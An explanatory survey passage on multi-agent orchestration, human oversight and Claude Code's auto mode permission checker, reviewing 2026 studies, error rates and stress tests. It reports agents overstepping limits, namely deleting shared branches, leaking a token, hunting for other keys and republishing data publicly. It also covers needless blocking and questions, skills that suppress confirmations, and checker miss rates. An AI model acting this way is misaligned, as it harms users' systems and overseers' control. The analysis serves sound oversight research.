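Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, tested newer models on 1,514 tasks that required finding evidence in files, databases, documents and web pages. In their teams, a planner divided the question among specialist agents, and a verifier accepted each result or sent it back. The effect depended on how a model behaved when it worked alone:

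| Habit when working alone | Models | Change in accuracy, in points | Cost compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the data | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −5.0 | 1.7 times |
| Often answers without looking | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | +22.8 | 4.0 times |
| Looks, but tends to give up | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | +1.8 | 2.3 times |

Orchestration added 35 points to GPT-5.5's score but less than one to Gemini 2.5 Flash's, although they began at similar levels (21% and 25%), so a low starting score does not explain the large gain. Extra effort does not explain most of it either. When the researchers required a single GPT-5.5 agent to use a tool before answering, or to make as many calls as the team, it closed at most 37% of the gap. It tended to take one action and then repeat its original answer. The planner and verifier helped because they demanded evidence,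 which this agent rarely looked for on its own.

The models in the first row already looked for evidence, so they had less to gain from that demand. The verifier also judged their work poorly. It under-intervened by approving 87% of their wrong answers, and over-intervened by rejecting good evidence. Working alone, GPT-6 Astra took four calls to answer correctly whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. In the team, the verifier refused to accept a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as evidence about fraud, and after 41 calls the team reported that nobody could determine the answer.

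Orchestration raised the careful models' scores for following the expected steps by 11 points while their answers got worse, so anyone checking only those scores would have missed the problem.

Other studies from 2026 suggest that how a team divides its work matters more than whether it has an orchestrator. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods that automatically design centrally coordinated teams. These teams mostly did worse than one model that answered five times and took the majority answer, and some cost ten times as much. A team that experts designed for a financial puzzle did better, at least with the stronger models. Its orchestrator was an ordinary program that gave each investor's calculations to separate agents and compared the results by fixed rules.

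In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw a task as a network of steps and look for links whose removal would split it into separate parts. Subordinate agents tended to help when the parts had few such links between them, while a single agent often handled tightly connected work better. In the online shop, one agent could translate the help pages while another edits the discount code. Splitting the code edit between two agents would be riskier, because each would need to know what the other had changed.

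### Delay and a single point of failure

In the study by Kim and colleagues, a team with an orchestrator averaged 27.7 reasoning turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and achieved about a third as many successes per token. Some of those turns run in parallel, so the delay is smaller than the extra work. But the agents have to wait while the orchestrator reads their results and decides what to do next.

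The orchestrator has more to read as the team grows. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) points out that every agent's result goes into one context window, which can overflow, and that the whole system may stop if the central agent crashes. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), the tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents and then rose. *Agensh* (2026) removes the orchestrator so that a team can grow to 1,024 agents, which share their findings directly. That avoids the bottleneck, but the team then needs another way to settle contradictions.

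An orchestrator that keeps running can still be a single point of failure. Reid and colleagues note that subordinate agents generally can't see the whole task, so if the orchestrator divides it badly, all their work suffers. Comparing their results won't reveal an omission such as the forgotten weekend sale, because the results may all agree. Someone would have to check them against the owner's original request.

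In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) examined 944 problem reports from 21 projects. Orchestration and execution formed the largest category, at 22%, and failed handovers were the most common problem in it. In one report, parallel agents kept repeating their tasks and the agent that should have combined the results never ran. These counts of reports don't show how often orchestrators fail in use.

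Stronger agents may help more than a stronger orchestrator. When Kim and colleagues mixed models of different strength on web research, teams with a weaker orchestrator and stronger agents did better than the reverse for all three companies' models, though by only 2 to 5 points.

### How repairs hide an agent's weakness

A checker that repairs errors also changes the evidence about how good an agent is, which Azevedo (2026) calls masking in *Minimal Oversight*. If the record contains only the repaired work, it shows the combined quality of the agent and checker.

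Suppose an agent succeeds on 66.7% of tasks and the checker catches and repairs 70% of its errors. Then

delivered success = 0.667 + (1 − 0.667) × 0.70 = 0.90

Out of 1,000 tasks, the agent gets 667 right, the checker repairs 233 and 100 remain wrong. Someone who sees only the delivered work would think the agent succeeds 90% of the time, which is 1.35 times its real rate. (Azevedo reaches 0.667 by starting with an agent that has a true success rate of 80% and giving less weight to old records. The arithmetic is the same for an agent that really does succeed two-thirds of the time.)

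Masking also makes a decline hard to notice. If the agent's own success rate fell from 66.7% to 50%, delivered success would fall only from 90% to 85%. If the orchestrator stopped checking the agent because of its 90% record, while the agent's own success rate was still 66.7%, errors would rise from 100 to 333 per 1,000 tasks.

An orchestrator should therefore base an agent's freedom on the agent's results before correction. Delivered success is still the right measure of whether the team's work is good enough for customers. Azevedo recommends recording results before and after correction whenever one agent hands work to another.

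Counting the checker's repairs can overstate the agent's own success rate, because errors that the checker misses look like successes. In the example, the log would show 233 repairs, which suggests a success rate of 76.7%, even though the agent also made 100 errors that the checker missed. A better method is to take a random sample of the agent's work before the checker corrects it, and have someone else grade it or run tests on it that the checker doesn't use. The sample needn't reach customers, so this doesn't have to let more errors through.

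Masking can grow along a chain of agents. Later agents receive work that still contains some errors, so they fail more often and their checkers have more to repair. In one of Azevedo's simulations, the ratio of delivered to uncorrected success rose from 1.77 at the first of five stages to 2.20 at the last.

How much work the checker can review also affects quality. In another of Azevedo's examples, an agent succeeds 55% of the time and a checker catches 65% of the errors in the work it reviews. The checker has to review at least 85% of the agent's work to reach 80% success. Of the problems Azevedo simulated separately, too little checking capacity caused the largest loss of quality.

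The model is theoretical, and the evidence for it comes mainly from simulations that share its assumptions. Azevedo also applied it to a reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items, but not to a system in use. The model assumes that every result is either right or wrong, that the checker's catch rate is fixed, and that agents don't adapt to being checked. An agent that came to rely on the checker might take less care, and its success rate before correction would then depend on whether it was being checked.

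The formula also omits cases where a checker spoils correct work, as the critic in the Writer experiment did. If the checker in the main example also spoiled 5% of the agent's correct results, delivered success would be 0.667 × 0.95 + 0.233, or about 87%. If a checker spoils more results than it repairs, the delivered work makes the agent look worse than it is, which is the opposite of masking. The careful models that Sourati and colleagues tested may look worse in this way, since they gave better answers without the team.

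## Agents that ask for help, and decisions passed to people

A central checker has to find out where an agent's work has gone wrong. The agent often has better information because it is the first to run into a problem, such as a missing file or a failed search. If the agent asks for help then, the orchestrator can step in without having to predict failure.

### A protocol for asking

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, built a system called POrchestra around such requests. In many earlier systems, the orchestrator can change an agent's goal or tools only by waiting for it to finish and then starting a new agent, which loses much of what the first one had learned. POrchestra works differently:

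1. The orchestrator gives the agent a subgoal, background information, a set of tools and a limit on the number of steps.
2. At each step, the agent either uses a tool or contacts the orchestrator. Its instructions suggest contact when it meets an obstacle it can't remove alone, such as an unclear task or a missing tool.
3. To ask for help, the agent pauses and sends a message with its status (progress, uncertainty and what is blocking it), a request for a specific change, and evidence from its tools. It can also submit a finished result or abandon the attempt.
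4. The orchestrator compares the request with the whole task. It can change the subgoal, information, tools or step limit, or end the agent's work.
5. If the orchestrator makes a change, the same agent resumes with its history intact.

In one test, the agent had to find the 2020 population of the island that the longest-lived vertebrate is named after, as Wikipedia reported it on 1 January 2021. The first search pointed to the Greenland shark, but the agent's tools kept returning newer population figures. It asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator added a tool for running code and explained how to query Wikipedia's page history, and the agent's next action found the answer. Although the agent was allowed to ask for help, it had already taken 26 actions, most of them repeated searches, by the time it did.

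Feng and colleagues tested POrchestra on GAIA, SWE-bench Verified and GAIA2. In GAIA2, agents use email, calendars and other apps while the situation changes. The table compares POrchestra's success rate with that of the best rival system, which was sometimes a single agent.

| Benchmark | Agents on DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agents on Gemini-3-Flash | Agents on DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 63.6% → 71.5% | 76.4% → 78.2% | 75.2% → 77.6% |
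| GAIA2 | 39.8% → 47.7% | 46.9% → 53.9% | 44.5% → 55.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% → 71% | 76% → 77% | 78% → 79% |

The average improvement is 9.1% of the rival's score, or about 4.6 percentage points. Most of it comes from GAIA2, where a reply to an email can change what the agent needs to do. The one-point gains on software faults could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also took tools away from agents at random mid-task. When agents could ask for help, the system recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. The researchers compared this with orchestrator check-ins every 5, 10 or 20 steps. More frequent check-ins led to more recoveries but cost more. On GAIA2, they helped with tasks whose requirements changed, but they could also interrupt work that was going well and lower overall success, much as the Writer critic did.

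Communication made up about a third of POrchestra's cost per GAIA task and about a tenth per GAIA2 task. POrchestra was still cheaper than the two orchestrators it was compared with, at about 10 cents per GAIA2 task against 16 and 17, because its agents wasted less work. The 10 cents includes the cost of any needless requests.

Each part of the message was useful, and leaving out the evidence lowered success most. Without evidence, the orchestrator has only the agent's claim that it needs another tool. This is a bigger problem when the agent asks for greater access. An agent like the one at PocketOS could ask for a key that can delete storage and mistakenly report that the volume belongs to staging. Feng and colleagues recommend explicit limits on what an agent can obtain this way, and human oversight for consequential actions.

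A request can also reveal the orchestrator's own mistake. If the deployment agent asks whether a sale is running, the orchestrator probably left the owner's condition out of its message. Feng and colleagues used such requests to train a small orchestrator, keeping only those that its earlier decision had caused. This filter is necessary because a user who changes the task halfway through will also prompt a request, however good the original instructions were. The orchestrator's success rate rose from 72.4% to 77.9% on GAIA and from 43.8% to 49.2% on GAIA2.

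### Questions the agent did not need to ask

An agent may also ask for help when it already has everything it needs. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave small models one-line requests such as "Ship the Sam draft now", each with a list of three items. The model had to either act on one item or ask one question. Each request appeared twice with the same wording, once with a list that left only one possible meaning and once with a list that made it ambiguous.

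When requests were clear, models from four families asked a question 84 to 90% of the time. The fifth, Phi-4, did so about 36% of the time. To find out why, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One probe predicted whether the model was about to ask a question, and another predicted whether the request was ambiguous.

In the four families that asked most, the second probe classified the request as clear even when the model went on to ask about it. The researchers then altered the models' internal signals. Shifting the signal for asking turned 72 to 100% of the needless questions into actions, depending on the family. Shifting the signal for ambiguity towards "clear", which they tried in two families, changed at most 1 of 74 questions in one and none of 76 in the other. So these models had represented the request correctly, but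 that representation did not seem to control whether they asked. Phi-4's needless questions, however, tended to come when its internal state was closer to "ambiguous".

If an agent often asks about clear requests, its questions are weak evidence that it lacks information. Suppose 10 of 100 requests are ambiguous (an invented share), and an agent asks about all 10 and about 85% of the other 90. About 77 of its 87 questions are needless. If the orchestrator passed them all to the shop's owner, she would soon start answering without reading them. The orchestrator should first check whether the request and the files already answer the question.

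Telling the agent to ask less may not help. When Zavattari and colleagues told one model not to ask unnecessary questions, the overseer had to step in more often in all three repetitions, with interventions rising from 67 to 80, 65 to 66 and 72 to 82. Altering the model's internal signal for asking only when the probes disagreed cut those numbers to 9, 0 and 2. But it also made the model act slightly more often on requests that were ambiguous, and the scoring treated such a guess as no worse than a needless question. For an agent that can delete data, a wrong guess would be far worse. An orchestrator also usually can't alter another model's internal signals.

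A related fault, repeating questions the user had already answered, had a simpler fix. Three models did this in 45 to 67% of episodes. When the researchers made the agent's earlier question visible in its context, the fault disappeared in both models they retested. An orchestrator should therefore check what is in an agent's context before concluding that the agent asks too much.

These results come from a toy task and models with at most 14 billion parameters. The researchers also excluded eight of thirteen model families, mostly because those models always or never asked about clear requests. The finding that four of the remaining five families showed the fault is therefore not an estimate of how common it is among agents in real use. A rule-based program produced the "human interventions", although two people who checked samples of its verdicts mostly agreed with them.

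An orchestrator can't rely on an agent's silence any more than on its questions. The PocketOS agent guessed which environment the volume belonged to without asking. An agent may also stay silent because it was instructed not to ask. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examined 1.53 million "skills", reusable sets of instructions that users can add to an agent. About 88,000 of them, or one in seventeen, loosened human control, for instance by skipping confirmations or telling the agent not to stop. Over two thirds of those did so unconditionally. Many of these instructions spread through a few widely copied skills, so users may have adopted them without choosing to.

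### How often Claude Code asks and people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines everyday use, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. It counts turns, each of which starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than interruptions did. This increase is consistent with the questions reflecting real uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that some may be unnecessary or badly timed.

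Experienced users of Claude Code approve its actions automatically more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions use automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9% over a similar range of experience. Anthropic's explanation is that new users have little reason to interrupt because they inspect each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem.

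That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who found the tool frustrating may also have given up long before their 750th session. Experienced users do still intervene, but the figures don't measure whether they do so at the right times. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has an interest in people trusting it with more.

### When a person should decide

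Normally, the user answers Claude Code's questions. When an orchestrator sits between the user and the agent, many of those questions don't need to reach a person. The table lists the most common reasons Anthropic found for Claude Code stopping, with a suggested responder for each.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Who should respond |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The orchestrator, unless the choice affects what the user wants or promised to others |
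| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | The orchestrator, or another agent that can run the test |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The orchestrator if the original conversation settles it, otherwise the user |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | A person, unless the orchestrator already has authority to grant that access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | A person if the action is serious and hard to undo |

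PocketOS needed its agent to ask for credentials. Such requests are evidently a common reason for Claude Code to stop, accounting for 12% of its stops, but that figure doesn't show how often an agent without the right login looks for another key instead.

The reason for involving a person differs between rows. The shop's owner decides about her customers' codes because that is a question of values, and she decides about new access because her original request didn't include it. With an irreversible deletion, a person may know something neither agent can find out, such as whether a copy exists elsewhere. If the person is no better informed than the orchestrator, escalation adds delay but little protection, and a technical check would be better.

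Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, has a framework for AI agents that calls for human approval at defined checkpoints. These include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. Repeated refusals by an automatic check can also trigger a request for human approval, as they do in Claude Code.

People would have far fewer decisions to make if they only had to approve irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions taken through its public programming interface were irreversible. However, a model made that estimate from limited context and could miss cases like the Railway command, where the command itself did not show that its effect was permanent.

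As an agent's work proves reliable without correction, the orchestrator can ask for approval less often. But a long run of good edits to the shop's code is little evidence that the agent will handle customer data well.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They are also expected to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily.

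These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force that July postponed them. According to National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems embedded in products.

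A team of agents that screens job applicants would probably fall under Article 14, while one that edits a shop's discount code normally would not. Where it applies, the article mostly specifies what people must be able to do and leaves open which decisions they must make. A recruiter who can stop the agents but never looks at their work has the power Article 14 calls for, yet may still miss all their mistakes. Anthropic opposes rules that require approval of every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily adding safety. That position suits its commercial interests, but its own figures give it some support. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and an automatic check did at least as well as manual review in Anthropic's tests.

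### Whether people can keep overseeing agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that using agents weakens the skills people need to oversee them. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

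Agents produce plans, tool calls and results faster than a person can read them, so the person begins to approve requests out of habit. Developers may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time they do less of the work themselves and become worse at spotting mistakes. If companies then train models on these habitual approvals, the models may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, because tired people approve them.

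The evidence for the first steps is stronger than the evidence for the last. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on overreliance and on the loss of skills under automation, but much of it concerns other technologies or people using AI to write and answer questions. They present the training loop as a possibility rather than an observed effect. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often is some evidence that people don't simply become passive, but they can interrupt often and still miss serious errors.

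One objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools help, but point out that people seldom study explanations closely, and that a wrong explanation can make them more confident in a bad decision.

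Their remedies cover both the software and the workplace:

- **Making people think before they approve.** The reviewer records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- **Asking less often.** The agent finishes a logical unit of work and submits it all for review, after automatic checks have dealt with whatever needs no judgment.
- **Testing the reviewer.** The organisation plants known errors in the agent's work and counts how many the reviewer catches.
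- **Preserving skills and attention.** People regularly do the task without AI, take breaks and rotate between jobs.
- **Choosing the right reviewer.** The person has the expertise to judge the work and doesn't benefit from approving it.

Planted errors are especially useful because they measure the share of errors a reviewer catches, which an approval rate can't. In the earlier example of masking, an agent got two thirds of its work right and a checker caught 70% of its errors, so 90% of the delivered work was correct. If that checker were a person whose catch rate fell to 40%, only 80% of the delivered work would be correct, even though the agent had not changed. Planted errors could reveal the decline before customers noticed it. They are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could misuse the results to judge employees' performance.

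Some of the remedies conflict. Asking people less often reduces fatigue but also gives them less practice, so an organisation that cuts approvals has more reason to set aside time for unaided work. That takes time from other tasks, and it makes sense only for people who already have the skill. The shop's owner may never have written code. She can decide what to do about her customers' codes, but a question about the expiry function should go to a developer or an automatic test, because her approval would add almost nothing.

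## Claude Code's auto mode: an automated check on every risky action

Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic reports that users approved 93% of these requests in March 2026 and 97% by August, and blames approval fatigue, in which people who face one prompt after another stop reading them. Users do still read some requests, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, though a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. Some people avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

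Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published on 25 March 2026, describes a replacement for the prompts. In auto mode, a second language model (the checker) reviews risky actions before they run and can block them. The checker isn't an orchestrator, because it doesn't assign work or correct it. It can do little more than block individual actions, whether agents are working alone or in teams.

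### Which actions reach the checker

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its own agents went too far. One agent deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third hit a login error and searched settings files for other keys, much as the agent at PocketOS did. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning the agent pursues the user's goal but takes steps the user would not have approved. It tuned auto mode to catch these, along with honest mistakes such as assuming a shared resource is a test one.

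Claude Code sorts actions into three groups:

1. **Actions that change nothing**, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do specific actions that the user has allowed in advance.
2. **Edits to files inside the project** also run without a check, because the user can review them afterwards in the project's version history.
3. **Everything else** goes to the checker. This includes most commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the start of a subordinate agent.

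The check has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt. An action that passes runs at once. If the model flags the action, it reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second verdict determines whether the action runs. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second review, which takes more time and computation, is rare.

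The checker has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside, weakening security and skipping reviews on shared systems. It treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

### Why the checker ignores the agent's explanations

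The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results that its tools returned.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file may contain instructions that an attacker planted and that the checker might otherwise follow. The agent does read tool results, so a separate program scans them first and adds a warning if anything looks like an attack.

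Anthropic also tried giving the checker other combinations of information. Including explanations and results made it catch fewer overreaching actions, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read and gave the agent's own framing more influence. The checker missed the fewest overreaching actions when it saw only the actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

This design leaves the checker without some of the information it needs. If an agent cancels a computing job by number, the checker can't determine whose job it is because it doesn't have the search results the number came from. Anthropic accepted this limitation in March and has since filled some of the gaps with facts that don't come from the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, for instance, Claude Code itself looks for such work and passes the result to the checker.

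### Denial with a reason

When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. The rest of the task continues. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

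False alarms do little harm if the agent can carry on after a block. Suppose the checker wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate Anthropic measured in March, and a session consists of 500 harmless actions. It will have two false alarms on average. If any false alarm ended the session, only about 13% of such sessions would finish (0.996^500, assuming the errors are independent). If each one only makes the agent retry once, nearly all of them can finish.

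After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and a person has to decide. Three independent false alarms in a row would be extremely unlikely at a rate of 0.4%, so a run of refusals nearly always has a common cause. The agent may keep trying to do something it shouldn't, or the checker may lack a fact about the user's systems and refuse every version of a legitimate step. Anthropic now gives the second as the usual explanation. The user can often tell which has happened, even though the count alone doesn't show it.

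Users can also lift a block by telling Claude that the action is allowed, but they have to name what makes it dangerous. For example, permission to force-push (overwrite the shared history of the code) must name the branch. The approval covers one action unless the user says it applies to later ones too.

### Checks on subordinate agents

Auto mode checks a subordinate agent's work at three points. Before the agent starts, the checker reads the task the orchestrator wrote and can block it. While the agent works, its risky actions go through the same two stages as any other agent's. When the agent finishes, and before the orchestrator reads its report, the checker reviews what the agent did.

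The first of these checks is necessary because a handover can make an orchestrator's idea look like the user's consent. The checker looks for consent in the user's messages, but in the subordinate agent's session, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Suppose the online shop's orchestrator forgets about the sale and tells the deployment agent to install the new version on Saturday. The installation looks like what the user wanted in the deployment agent's session, but the checker in the orchestrator's session still has the owner's condition and can notice the conflict.

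Auto mode treats a condition like the owner's as a reason to block an action. Only the owner can lift the condition, so the agent can't proceed by deciding for itself that the sale has ended. However, the condition exists only in the conversation, and it may be lost when Claude Code condenses older messages to save space in a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule in the settings for anything that must never happen.

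The check at the end deals with an agent that began with a harmless task and then read something that misled it. If the checker finds the agent's work suspicious, the orchestrator still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. This mild response is reasonable because discarding the report would lose all the agent's findings whenever the checker was wrong. But the warning can't undo anything the agent has already done, and the orchestrator must still judge how much of the report to believe. In March, Anthropic gave error rates for single actions but not for the two handover checks, so it is unclear how often either check helps.

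Some subordinate agents can't ask a person for permission. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that when a Claude Code agent works in the background, any request it would have shown the user is automatically refused, and cases the agent can't resolve go to the agent above it. This stops harmful actions, but it also needlessly stops harmless ones, since the orchestrator can't give the user's consent either.

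### The error rates from March

Anthropic tested the two stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

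The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can lift a block but never add one. Each block it lifts either removes a false alarm or creates a miss.

If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous (an invented share), the first stage alone would block about 849 harmless actions, and both stages together about 40. The second stage would therefore prevent about 809 false alarms but let through about one more dangerous action. If each false alarm wastes a minute, the second stage saves the agent more than 13 hours. That time is worth more than an old branch that someone can restore, but much less than a company's live database. Anthropic has since made some blocks absolute. For example, the checker should never approve sending secrets or code outside, even if the user asks. Organisations can also add their own rules.

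The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which got through, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a checker to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to overwriting the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. It concluded that auto mode was clearly better for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably worse for people who read every request carefully.

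### A trial with 1,053 testers

In August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on most plans and published a trial suggesting that few people read permission prompts carefully. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

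| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so having both the testers and the checker review every command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed level.

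The testers had little to lose, because they worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and approving the command did no damage. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably look harder. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 97% approval rate among real users suggests that people approve out of habit outside the trial too, though most real requests are presumably harmless and deserve approval.

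Anthropic commissioned this trial of its own product. The trial also did not report how often either side raised false alarms, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too wide for these doubts to reverse the result for tired people and obvious dangers. The result is much weaker evidence about an expert who reviews a few important actions, and Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

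The evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode whenever he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions contain more dangerous work, and some of the gap would exist even if the two kinds of review were equally good.

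Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the checker is useful. It may be, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and about 26 harmless actions per session, about 10% of sessions would include at least one false alarm.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of the attacks used in the test, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known examples.

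### The outside stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published miss rate. The researchers, who work at universities in Hong Kong and Zurich, tested auto mode in April on requests that leave something important unclear.

They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things they might affect and how risky the setting was. Each had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to touch. The agents worked in isolated test environments, and a Claude model compared each of their 253 changes with the key. A person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

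Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised changes (81%). Of those 115, 51 were edits to project files, which skip the check by design, and the checker reviewed and allowed the other 64. It blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised changes it reviewed (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%), so on these requests users could not tell from a refusal whether the agent had overstepped.

A November retest in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain this. It used the same requests on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each product's checker missed more than half of the unauthorised actions, so the weakness isn't specific to Anthropic. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. For example, a user might ask the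 agent to delete old files belonging to a range of tickets without saying whose files, when the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated these limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The published error rates for Claude Code now look like this:

| Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed | Harmless or authorised actions blocked |
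|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: actual overreach | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August: clearly dangerous commands | 11% | not reported |
| Ji and colleagues: unclear requests, all changes | 81% | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues: only changes the checker reviewed | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues: unclear requests, first run | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues: same actions, judged again | 67% | 42% |
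| Yang and colleagues: same actions, limits stated | 8% | 2% |

The rates differ mostly because the tests measured different things. Anthropic's 52 actions had seemed wrong to someone at the time or soon after, and the August commands were plainly dangerous. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so a command could look routine and still affect the wrong person's job. They also counted changes that the checker never received, and they say their rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%. Chance also affects the rates. Yang and colleagues had only 24 unauthorised actions from Claude Code, and three rounds of judging the same 24 produced 13, 10 and 16 misses.

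The requests don't explain all of the failures. Under Anthropic's own standard, an action counts as unauthorised unless the user has authorised it, and its March article gives the example of a user who says "cancel my job" and an agent that picks the closest match. Auto mode is supposed to block that, but in the stress test it let through 17 of 32 unauthorised changes to jobs. A checker that applied this standard consistently would have refused far more of them, though it would probably have refused more legitimate changes too.

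A more capable checker did not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5, which declined to answer every time it reached the second stage. Claude Code treats no answer as a refusal of the action, so misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but false alarms rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When Claude Code's agent attempted all 128 tasks again with the added sentence, it proposed no unauthorised action, and the share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94%. An orchestrator writes its subordinate agents' instructions, so it could add such a sentence to each set. But it can state only the limits it knows, whereas the researchers copied theirs from the answer key. Someone has to ask the user about the rest, yet auto mode encourages Claude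 to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

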